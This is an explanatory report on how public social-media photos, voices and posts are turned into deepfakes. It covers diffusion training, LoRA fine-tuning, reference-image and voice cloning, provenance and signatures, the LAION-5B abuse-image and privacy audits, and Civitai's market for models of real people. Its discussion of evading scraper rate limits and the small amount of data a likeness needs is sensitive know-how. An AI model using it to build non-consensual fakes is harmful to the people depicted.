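# Fake content made from social-media posts, and what provenance and encryption can do about it

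## How shared photos, voices and posts become fakes

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording, made or altered with AI, that shows an identifiable person doing or saying something they never did or said. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) traces the word to a Reddit user called "deepfake", who used AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Early tools merged one person's face into footage of someone else, while current ones can generate a person's appearance from scratch, in almost any place, pose or company. Bariach and colleagues thought this change was big enough to need a new name, "likeness generation", but people still commonly use "deepfake" for both.

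Much of the raw material for fakes is public. People post holiday pictures, clips of themselves talking, and years of comments, and anyone who can view a post can usually copy it. Criminal uses of fakes include fraud, blackmail, defamation and sexual images made without consent, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to check images and video, reports that people can do little better than chance at telling real faces from those made by an older kind of image generator, and may even find the synthetic faces more trustworthy.

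### Models, training and scraping

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new images, sound, video or text resembling its training data, the examples its developers used to build it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are a very long list of numbers.

Training a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, works roughly as follows. Software adds random speckle ("noise") to a photo from the training data and runs the model to predict that noise. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual noise. After a huge number of rounds, the predictions become good. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what it predicts to be noise until an image remains. A written prompt steers the process.

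Developers often get their examples by scraping, which means using a program to copy content from websites or apps in bulk. Scraping a page may still be unlawful even if the page is public. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), sixteen privacy authorities from around the world pointed out that privacy law in most jurisdictions still covers personal data that anyone can see.

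### Three routes from a post to a fake

Suppose a woman named Marta posts a photo of herself on a beach to a public account. The photo can be used to make a fake in three ways. It can be one of perhaps billions of examples used to train a base model, one of a few dozen used to train a model of Marta alone, or a reference input to a model that has already been trained.

A base model is trained on a broad collection of data, before anyone adapts it to a narrower purpose. For Marta's photo to become part of that training data, whoever assembles the collection has to copy it, and so does any developer who trains on it. A platform that trains on its own users' posts already holds the file. Both situations have led to lawsuits. Users of Facebook and Instagram accuse Meta of illegally harvesting their facial data to train AI models (Law360, *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*). Outside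 companies accused of scraping YouTube videos face similar claims. A judge refused to dismiss a suit against the video-generation company Runway AI (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*), and Snap lost a similar ruling in August 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*). Those rulings let the cases proceed but do not establish that the scraping happened as alleged.

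Meta argues in its defence that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photos. Whatever the argument's merits in court, this is difficult to show. Jia and colleagues distinguish between a photo's presence in a dataset, its influence on the model, and its reproduction in an output, which are easily confused. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, especially images that occur many times in the data, but failing to extract a photo from a model does not show that the photo was absent from training.

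One beach picture among billions probably does very little to help a model reproduce Marta's face. Bariach and colleagues note that models trained on many different people tend to produce average or indistinct faces, so a stranger who types her name will most likely get somebody else. Celebrities are an exception, because public datasets contain many labelled pictures of them. Still, the base model learned from pictures like Marta's how a face turns, how sunlight falls on skin and what a beach looks like, and the two more personal routes build on that general skill.

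Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a small, specific set of examples. Someone who wants a model of Marta gathers photos of her, including the beach picture, and trains the base model on them. A popular method, LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The resulting model can generate pictures of Marta in scenes that were never photographed. Anyone who later downloads it can do the same without having her photos or seeing her account, because the model file now encodes her likeness.

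*No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as demanding in computing power and sensitive to its settings. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's parameters, which some developers publish but the companies behind many of the strongest image models do not. Outsiders cannot train a LoRA on a model they can reach only through a website.

A reference input gets around all of this. It is a photo, clip or text that a user gives to a finished model, with no training on it, and one picture can be enough. *Adapter Shield* (2025), a study of defences against this kind of copying, gives the reason such methods appeared: several pictures of the same person are often hard to come by. Xiong and colleagues break the process into two stages. First an encoder, a separate network trained earlier on large numbers of images, turns Marta's face into a list of numbers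 that describes her identity. Then the generator takes in those numbers while it removes noise. At each step one can compare two noise predictions for the half-finished picture x, one made with Marta's identity y and one without it. The push toward her face is proportional to

−[ε(x, t, y) − ε(x, t, ∅)]

where ε is the predicted noise, t the step and ∅ stands for "no identity given". The generator's parameters stay as they were. Many commercial models now skip the add-on encoder and accept a photo directly, next to the written instruction.

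Someone making a fake from a shared post needs a copy of the post, and a screenshot is enough. If they use an online service to make the fake, the service receives a copy too.

*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) compared methods for reproducing a person's likeness from reference photos. It covered about 300 people and used face-recognition software to score how closely each output matched the real person, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI model working from reference images, averaged 0.64 when it placed people in new scenes and 0.68 when it edited existing photos. Its score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four further edits of the same picture. Fine-tuning with LoRA brought several other models closer to the person's real appearance, though less consistently and often with worse image quality. Ren and colleagues work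 for Phota Labs, whose own product won the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The lower scores of rival products also don't show that their images would fail to fool people, because the test measured exact likeness and a fake seen on a phone screen may work with a much looser match.

Voice cloning has changed in the same way. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a study that used cloned voices to improve speech recognition for people with a speech disorder, describes models that can speak any text in a person's voice after seconds of sample audio, without training on that person. Longer samples help only a little. In tests of *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated similarity to the real speaker at 3.87 with a two-second sample, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight, on a scale where 5 is the usual maximum.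 One sentence spoken by Marta in a beach video may be enough to clone her voice. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, warns that a single photograph can now yield convincing video of a real person. Written posts can be used too. A user can paste them into a language model to imitate the writer or to tailor a message to that person.

### Confidentiality, integrity and provenance

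Three computer security concepts are relevant to Marta's problem. Confidentiality is about who can read a file. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity is about whether anyone has improperly changed or destroyed the file. Provenance is a record of where the file came from and how it was changed. For example, it might record that a certain camera took the picture on 3 August and that an editing program later cropped it.

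Encryption is a main tool for confidentiality, along with access controls such as a private account; IEEE, the engineers' association, lists both. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For example, the word BEACH can be encrypted with a secret key of five random numbers, 4, 17, 2, 20 and 9. Moving each letter that many places down the alphabet turns BEACH into FVCWQ. A friend with the key can count back to BEACH, but a stranger can't tell which word is right, because some other set of five numbers would turn FVCWQ into any other five-letter word. Phones encrypt the numbers that make up a photo in a similar way, with more complex mathematics. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients hold the keys, so the service that carries the photo cannot read it.

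But Marta's friend has to unscramble the picture to look at it, and then has an ordinary photo that can be saved or forwarded. Scrambling a public post wouldn't limit who can see it, because everyone would need the key.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It helps with integrity because it changes if the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello" with a capital letter. If Marta keeps the hash of her beach photo and somebody alters a single pixel, the new file's hash will not match. The hash of a copy that a platform has compressed will not match either, so some systems use "perceptual" hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes only a little.

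NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) points out that whoever changes a file can also compute a new hash and overwrite the old one stored beside it. A digital signature fixes this weakness because producing it requires the signer's secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In a toy example, suppose the photo's hash is 5, Marta's secret key is 7, and her published numbers are 3 and 33. To sign the photo, she raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is her signature. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, and divide by 33. The remainder is 5, the same as the hash. If someone had changed the photo so that its hash was 6, the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could work out her secret key, so real keys of this type have hundreds of digits.

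Signatures can also protect a provenance record, as they do in Content Credentials, the main industry standard for such records. NIST compares the signature's function to that of a notary. It shows that the signer attested to the record, but the record may still be false if the signer was mistaken. Anyone checking the signature also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to Marta, usually that an organisation people trust has vouched for it.

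Signing a photo does not stop people from copying it. Suppose Marta signs her beach photo before she posts it. The signature is attached to the photo but does not encrypt it, and anyone who views the post has to receive the pixels. A stranger can save the file with its signature, and the copy will pass the signature check because it is identical to the original. The stranger can also take a screenshot, which shows the same face but has no signature. An image generator can use either copy.

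The fake will carry no valid signature from Marta. But most genuine photos online carry none either, and NIST notes that records stored inside a file often disappear when people share it through social media, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that a photo is fake. If someone circulates a doctored version of the beach photo, Marta can at least produce the signed original and let people compare the two.

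### What to ask of a defence

Any defence can be judged partly by which step it acts on, whose cooperation it needs, and whether it helps with copies already taken.

The step matters because a measure can work well against one route and do little against another. Platforms try to stop scraping by capping how many profiles an account may visit in an hour or a day, setting puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and blocking suspicious internet addresses. The sixteen privacy authorities judged that such measures, in combination, can be particularly effective against mass scraping, but conceded that none is guaranteed to work, because careful scraping in small volumes looks much like ordinary browsing. That limit applies to most of what Marta has to fear from an individual, since someone who wants one photo of her, or thirty, behaves like any other visitor.

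Protective perturbations are faint changes to an image meant to keep models from learning from it or editing it well. They take effect after someone has obtained a copy. Xiong and colleagues found that perturbations designed to disrupt fine-tuning lose much of their effect when the attacker instead uses the photo as a reference input, because the face then passes through an encoder that the designers had not planned for.

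Marta can make her account private or alter a picture without anyone else's cooperation. Limits on scraping depend on the platform, and platforms have mixed motives. Several told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that they allow some mass collection under contract, for their own or others' commercial benefit, and that they find it hard to tell whether the recipients keep to the agreed uses. A signed provenance record needs even more cooperation, because the camera or editing program has to create it, the platform has to preserve it, and the viewer has to look at it.

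Most defences do nothing about copies that have already been taken. If Marta deletes the beach photo, encrypts her albums or registers an objection to AI training, she may prevent the next copy, but she won't remove the one in a stranger's folder or any model already trained on it. Jia and colleagues make the same point about opt-out registries, which record what a person wants now but can't show what happened to copies already in circulation. A label on AI output, or a signed original to compare with the fake, can still be of some use at that stage, provided the person looking at the fake sees the label or the original.

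## LAION-5B: public web images as training data for image generators

Marta's beach photo could be used to train a base model without anyone choosing or even looking at it. The best-documented example of how this happens is LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit, released it in 2022, and developers trained Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, on parts of it. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so much of what outsiders know about the personal photos used to train image generators comes from open lists like this one.

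### From web pages to a list of links

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the *LAION-5B* dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that adds a snapshot of around 3 billion pages roughly every month. Their software searched the code of those pages for images with alt-text, a short description for people who can't see the picture. They used the alt-text as each image's caption. About 300 rented machines then downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links in ten to fifteen minutes.

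Many captions on the web have little to do with the picture, so the team next used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to discard bad matches. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the results, and divides by the lengths of both lists (the "length" of 3, 4 is 5, by Pythagoras's theorem). If CLIP turned Marta's photo into 3, 4 and the caption "woman on a beach" into 4, 3, the score would be (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. A caption with the list 4, −3 would score 0. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and even good matches score far below 1. The team dropped English pairs under 0.28 and all others under 0.26, which cut about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion.

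This filter tests only whether the text matches the image, so a photo of a child with the child's full name as its caption can pass.

LAION published the dataset as a table. Each row holds a link to an image, its caption, its dimensions, the similarity score, and automatic estimates of whether the image is sexual or has a watermark. The table contains no pictures, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download each one from its original address. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only and advised against using it in finished products without careful checks, but developers of commercial image generators used it anyway.

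### How a model learns from the pairs

Stable Diffusion grew out of a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It follows the routine of adding noise to a picture and training a model to predict that noise, with two additions. Software first compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, z, which saves a great deal of computing, and the model receives the caption along with the noisy array. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

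L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise the software added, t is a randomly chosen step that sets the amount of noise, and z_t is the compressed image mixed with that noise. The caption is y, and τ(y) is the caption turned into numbers by a text encoder. The model's parameters are θ, and the noise it predicts is ε_θ. The double bars and the square denote the sum of the squared differences between the real and predicted noise. The average covers all the training pairs, steps and random draws of noise.

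Suppose one number in z is 0.5, the noise is 1, and the mixture at this step keeps 0.8 of the image and adds 0.6 of the noise. The mixture is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. A model that predicts 0.7 for the noise is wrong by 0.3, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the loss. If it had predicted 1, subtracting 0.6 from the mixture and dividing by 0.8 would recover exactly 0.5. Predicting the noise therefore amounts to working out the original image.

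The model can also use the caption to lower its loss. When Marta's photo is almost all speckle, the word "beach" is a good clue that the bottom of the picture should be the colour of sand, and over millions of examples the model learns to associate the word with how beaches look. Her name is a much weaker clue, since the other Martas in the data have different faces.

### What auditors found in the lists

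Because LAION-5B was open, outsiders could check it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material. David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on the misuse of technology. Without viewing the images, his team first sent links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexual to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked matches. The team then widened the search to images that resembled confirmed cases and compared exact hashes with a US database.

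The researchers found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that some came from mainstream social media sites. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team tried were already dead. Thiel guessed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the total might be two to five times what they had found. LAION withdrew the dataset within a day or so of the news.

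The effect of those images on what the models can do is less clear. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two without having seen any abuse images. The abuse images probably had some effect too, especially where the same victim's picture appeared repeatedly.

Ordinary family photos were in the list too. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photos of Brazilian children, and a second investigation, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), found 190 of Australian children. One showed two boys aged 3 and 4 in front of a mural, and its caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Another was a frame from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it wouldn't appear in searches. The organisation examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset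 each time, or fewer than 5,850 pictures, so the total number of such photos can't be determined from these counts.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used a random sample to estimate how many job applications are in CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs that other researchers released in 2023. Like LAION-5B, CommonPool comes from Common Crawl, and the two overlap heavily. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, 12.8 million pairs, used software to read any text in the pictures, and searched for words such as "resume". This produced 3,634 images they could open. They checked these by hand and found 805 that looked like real job applications, including 168 whose subject they could match to someone online by at least three details, such as an employer or a university. Scaling up from the 168 gives an estimate of 136,000 to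 200,000 such documents in all of CommonPool. The estimate is low because a keyword search misses many résumés and some applicants have no public profile. They also found passports, credit cards and children's birth certificates.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by marking faces for the download program to blur. Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million real faces. They had noticed the problem in 139 pictures of people whose captions gave their full name and their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The detector had marked no face in 20 of those pictures. Anyone who downloads the data can also turn the blurring off.

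### What the cleaned list changed

In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations had supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and LAION compared them with hashes it had computed for its own dataset the year before. This let it remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION calls that number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only material those organisations already knew about, and an exact hash doesn't match a resized copy.

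Thiel had pointed out that anyone could compare the old list with a corrected one, see which links were gone, and use them as a directory of abuse images. LAION therefore removed many other links at the same time. One version of the new list omits about 65 million entries that software flagged as suspicious, and a stricter version omits about 176 million, so the illegal links are a tiny fraction of those removed.

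LAION also deleted the 399 links it had received from Human Rights Watch. LAION wrote that only some of them contained private information, while Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) counts 720 children in the photos. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos were gone from the new list.

LAION could not recall the old list from people who had already downloaded it, and could only urge them to switch to the new one. The pictures those people had fetched stayed on their disks, as did the models. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and at the end of 2023 he knew of no platform that had removed them.

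Deleting the original photo has some effect, because the lists contain the addresses of images and not the images themselves. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked two years before. If Marta takes down her beach picture, later users of the list will get an error at that address. LAION told Human Rights Watch that removing photos from the web was the best protection. But the caption stays in the table, and the picture may have been copied to other sites. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a US social security number to a social media account in the holder's own name, but CommonPool had picked up a copy from a different site. That copy would have survived if the holder had deleted the post.

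### General skill and memorised pictures

Whether the surviving models matter to Marta depends on what they retained from her picture. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out that a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss on its training data would simply reproduce that data. To see why this usually doesn't happen, they trained models on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small grey pictures of celebrities' faces. The models produced good new faces after about 100,000 rounds of training, regardless of the number of pictures. They began copying after roughly 300 rounds for every picture in the set, which is 300,000 rounds for 1,000 pictures and 3 million for 10,000. Developers with a lot of data therefore normally stop training long before copying begins.

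Experiments with other small models fit this account. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained generators on different numbers of tiny photographs and generated 500 images from each. With 100 training photographs, 483 of the 500 images were copies. The number of copies fell to 103 with 500 photographs, to 2 with 1,000, and to 0 with 2,000 or more.

Large models do copy some pictures, however. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration. The researchers reasoned that a model is far more likely to memorise a picture that occurs many times in its data, so they took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random noise normally produces different pictures, so if at least 10 of the 500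 were nearly identical, they treated the image as probably memorised. They recovered over a hundred near-exact copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including a portrait of the author Ann Graham Lotz, which they got by typing her name. This was a very small share of the captions they tried, even though they had picked the ones most likely to work.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which researchers trained 16 smaller models of their own and recovered 1,280 training images from about a million outputs. This shows that copying isn't confined to one product, but the researchers could compare every output with the training set, which an outsider usually can't do.

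Later work has mostly returned to the same early models. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced part of the problem to how Stable Diffusion 1.4 handles short prompts. The text encoder needs a fixed-length input, so it fills the unused space by repeating the prompt's end marker. That marker carries a summary of the whole prompt, and repeating it gives the summary too much weight, which pulls the output toward one stored picture. Stable Diffusion 2.1 fills the space differently, and exact copying largely disappears. However, *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests for image and language models, ranks Stable Diffusion 2 highest for memorisation among the generators it covers. The two results concern slightly different versions and measure different things. Kim and No looked for near-exact copies, while the *MMDT* tests found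 that models retain subjects and concepts much more strongly than exact pixels.

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that some generators also make partial copies, reproducing most of a training picture and varying the rest, even when their developers had removed duplicates from the data.

Copied training images are hard to count. Majhi and Bagchi re-examined 61 pictures that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4. A test designed to keep false alarms to about 5% confirmed 36 of them, and a version more sensitive to occasional copying confirmed 46. The others may also be memorised, but the tests may have been too strict to detect them. Kim and No add that nobody had yet systematically examined newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and for the closed commercial models outsiders have no training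 set to compare with.

None of these studies suggests that a model is likely to reproduce a photo that appears once among billions, so LAION had fairly good grounds to dispute Human Rights Watch's warning that models could reproduce the children's photos exactly. But Human Rights Watch also argued that photos of real children help models make convincing pictures of any child, which a model can do without memorising any particular child.

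### Why a famous face comes out and a private one does not

Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognisable image that was not a copy of any training picture. The model had been trained on enough different pictures labelled with his name to connect the name with his face, just as it connects "beach" with sand.

Few people have that many labelled pictures. Hong and colleagues searched their CommonPool sample for the names of some 48,000 well-known people and found 45,829 of them, in about 113,000 image-caption pairs. This implies an average of roughly 2,500 pictures per name in the full dataset. The most famous people have far more, and Donald Trump appears more than twice as often as anyone else. Marta may have one picture, or five, perhaps with only her first name in the caption, so typing her name produces somebody else.

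The number of labelled copies matters more here than fame. A private person whose picture goes viral under her name could be in the same position as Lotz. Some services also refuse to depict people their models could depict. In the *MMDT* tests, OpenAI's DALL-E models sometimes rejected celebrities' names, while the open models did not.

So somebody who wants a fake of Marta will normally have to supply a picture of her face. According to Human Rights Watch, at least 85 girls in Brazil have reported harassment by classmates who took pictures from the girls' social media profiles and used AI tools to make sexual fakes of them. The tools had learned to make images in general from huge numbers of other people's photos, and the classmates supplied the likenesses from the girls' own posts.

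### Keeping scrapers out

A login wall is the simplest barrier. The site sends pages only to people who have signed in, so a general web crawler, which has no account, gets nothing. It protects pages only from the day it goes up. Hong and colleagues found that one site, the source of 0.4% of CommonPool's images, now shows visitors a login screen. They couldn't tell whether the site added the screen before or after the scraping, but the images were in the dataset either way. A login wall also does little to stop someone targeting Marta, because anyone can open an account.

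Scrapers can get around rate limits, the caps on how much one account or internet address may view, by spreading the work across many machines. If a job is split evenly across 300 machines, the number LAION used, each address makes only a three-hundredth of the requests. Sites can also recognise a scraping program and refuse it. In the CommonPool sample, about 4% of all links failed because the server denied permission. Some of those links opened normally in a browser, which suggests that the site was blocking the program specifically. The dataset's makers had nonetheless downloaded all of those images in 2023.

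Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts that automated visitors should stay out of, but nothing in the technology enforces it. Common Crawl follows these requests, but many sites only began to turn away AI crawlers in 2023, after the 2014 to 2022 snapshots that CommonPool draws on. According to Hong and colleagues, the program that downloads CommonPool ignores robots.txt, although it does obey a separate tag that a site can attach to individual images. That tag stopped about 51,000 of 12.8 million downloads. Only a site's operator can set the file or the tag, so Marta can't use either to protect a photo on a social network.

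With opt-outs, Marta has to do the work instead. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, offers a tool that lets people search for their data and ask for its removal, and Content Credentials can include a "do not train" entry in the file. To use the search tool, Marta would first have to suspect that her picture was in a dataset she has probably never heard of. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

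Platforms have also gone to court, with limited success in the United States. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, and lost the main part of the case in January 2024. A federal judge in California held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out, and that Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped pages behind the login. In May 2024 another judge of the same court dismissed a similar suit by X, formerly Twitter. Users keep the copyright in what they post on X and only license it to the company, so the judge ruled that X could not use state law to control who copies public posts. Both decisions give platforms more reason to require a login, since they have a stronger claim against someone who signed in and accepted their terms.

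The more recent suit against Runway AI over YouTube videos relies instead on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Under that law, how a company obtained a video can matter even if anyone could watch it. California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves, while the European Union's has no such general exemption. Regulators in several countries have fined Clearview AI, which scraped photos from social media to build a face-recognition database.

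These measures are all aimed at outsiders. Meta also trains models on its own users' public posts, which it can access without scraping.

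## Civitai: models trained to depict one particular person

A base model given Marta's name generates images of somebody else, but anyone with a few dozen pictures of her can fine-tune the model to generate her. Until May 2025, people could publish such models of others on Civitai, a US website for sharing image models that opened in November 2022. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had 12 to 13 million visitors a month two years after it opened. Most of Civitai's models of real people were LoRAs, which take little computing power to train and are easy to share.

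### How LoRA works

Most of an image generator's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. At each layer of the network, the software multiplies a list of numbers that represents the half-finished picture by a matrix W to get a new list. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in W. LoRA leaves W frozen, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + BA

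If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can add the two.

A 3 by 3 matrix with r = 1 shows why fewer numbers are needed. If B is the column (1, 2, 3) and A is the row (4, 0, 5), the rows of BA are (4, 0, 5), (8, 0, 10) and (12, 0, 15). Six numbers determine all nine, but every row must be a multiple of the same row. With r = 16, each row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. That allows much more varied changes, though still only a small part of those possible with full fine-tuning.

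For a 3 by 3 matrix the reduction is small, but it grows quickly with size. The large matrix W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At r = 16, B and A together hold 4,096 × 16 + 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or one for every 128 in W.

Training works as usual, except that the software adjusts only B and A. For every number it adjusts, it normally stores several more, such as a running average of recent corrections, so adjusting fewer numbers saves a lot of memory. The saving is less than 128-fold because the frozen W must still be in memory and each round still runs through the whole model. The resulting file is also small. At two bytes per number, B and A take up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with about 34 megabytes for this W.

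Such a small change is enough because the base model has already learned to draw people by training on collections like LAION-5B, so the LoRA only has to add what distinguishes one face from others. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that some of the most popular models of real people used around 200 pictures, while many uploaders said they had used as few as 20, which plenty of people have of themselves on a public account. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a home computer. These are the makers' own figures, and the researchers didn't train any models to check them.

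### What the Oxford researchers counted

Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the listings of all Civitai models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They analysed tags, descriptions and download counts but did not run the models, because that would have meant making deepfakes. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Four in five were LoRAs. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

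Few uploaders can have shared these models for the money, since tips for all of them totaled roughly $1,500 in the site's virtual currency, or about four cents per model.

Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and about 500 had a YouTube tag. One model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The training pictures for someone that little known probably came from their own posts.

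To find out whom the models depicted, the researchers took a second sample of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger site that hosts AI models of every kind. All of them were versions of Stable Diffusion or of Flux, a newer family of open image models. The researchers left out rarely downloaded models and checked the names and descriptions of the rest by hand. They counted a model as a deepfake model if it was meant to make realistic pictures of an identifiable person. About 2,080 models met that definition, and 96% of those depicted women. All but about 200 were on Civitai. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the month's Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample depicted real people.

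These counts depend on what uploaders wrote. Some models tagged "Celebrity" may not depict a real person, and models of real people without the tag are missing. The researchers also inferred gender from names and kept 716 possible duplicates that appeared on both sites. The download total doesn't show how many people used the models or how many images they made, because one person may have downloaded hundreds of models and can make any number of images with each. The counts also exclude models that people trained at home and never published. Models of classmates or former partners are probably more likely to go unpublished, since few strangers would want them.

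Tags are an especially poor guide to how many of the models were used to make sexual images. About 5,000 had the tag "sexy" and only 77 the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words. The prohibition applied to pictures on the site, so in practice Civitai accepted a model of a real woman as long as its sample images were innocuous, whatever the model could produce on someone's own computer. Users could also combine the model with a base model made for pornography. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, most of the celebrity LoRAs its reporters later reviewed had file names or descriptions showing that they were intended for that.

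### Paid requests

Civitai users who couldn't or didn't want to train a model could post a "bounty", a request with a reward. They described what they wanted and uploaded example images, and other users competed to supply it. Soon after the feature appeared, most requests involving real people were for celebrities and influencers, but 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* mentions at least one for a private person with no significant presence online.

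Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 60% asked for a LoRA. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick out requests for deepfakes, and a human annotator checked each result. That left 323 requests, or 6.7% of the bounties. Of these, 289 were for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men. Actors were by far the largest group depicted, with smaller numbers of influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

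The true share may be somewhat higher. GPT-4.1 refuses to process very explicit images, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of bounties that Civitai had rated as sexual. It could have missed requests whose target was identifiable only from the example pictures, which might help explain why only 24 of the 323 were in the sexual category.

Across all types, the average bounty was about $5 to $6, not counting private arrangements between users. For that price, a requester could get a reusable LoRA.

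In four cases, the requester claimed to be asking for a model of themselves or their spouse. One of them did not say that the example pictures showed his or her wife until other users had questioned the ethics of the request. The claim may have been true, but Civitai had no procedure for asking the woman.

Civitai had a notice for requests involving real people, which reminded users to keep the images non-sexual and told the person depicted how to request removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake bounties but only 58% of the sexual ones. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for real people. Requests continued to appear, and Ghosh and colleagues still found deepfake bounties on the site when they wrote their paper.

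Civitai evidently could screen uploads to enforce its rules when it considered the matter serious enough. It prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models meant for child sexual abuse material.

### The ban of May 2025

Payment companies got Civitai to change more than its critics had. 404 Media reported that, under pressure from these companies, the site stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find. Its card processor dropped it anyway. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, users would no longer be able to buy the site's currency by credit card from 23 May 2025.

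The day before that deadline, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, including harmless ones. According to its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), the change was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies and had to be complete within the week.

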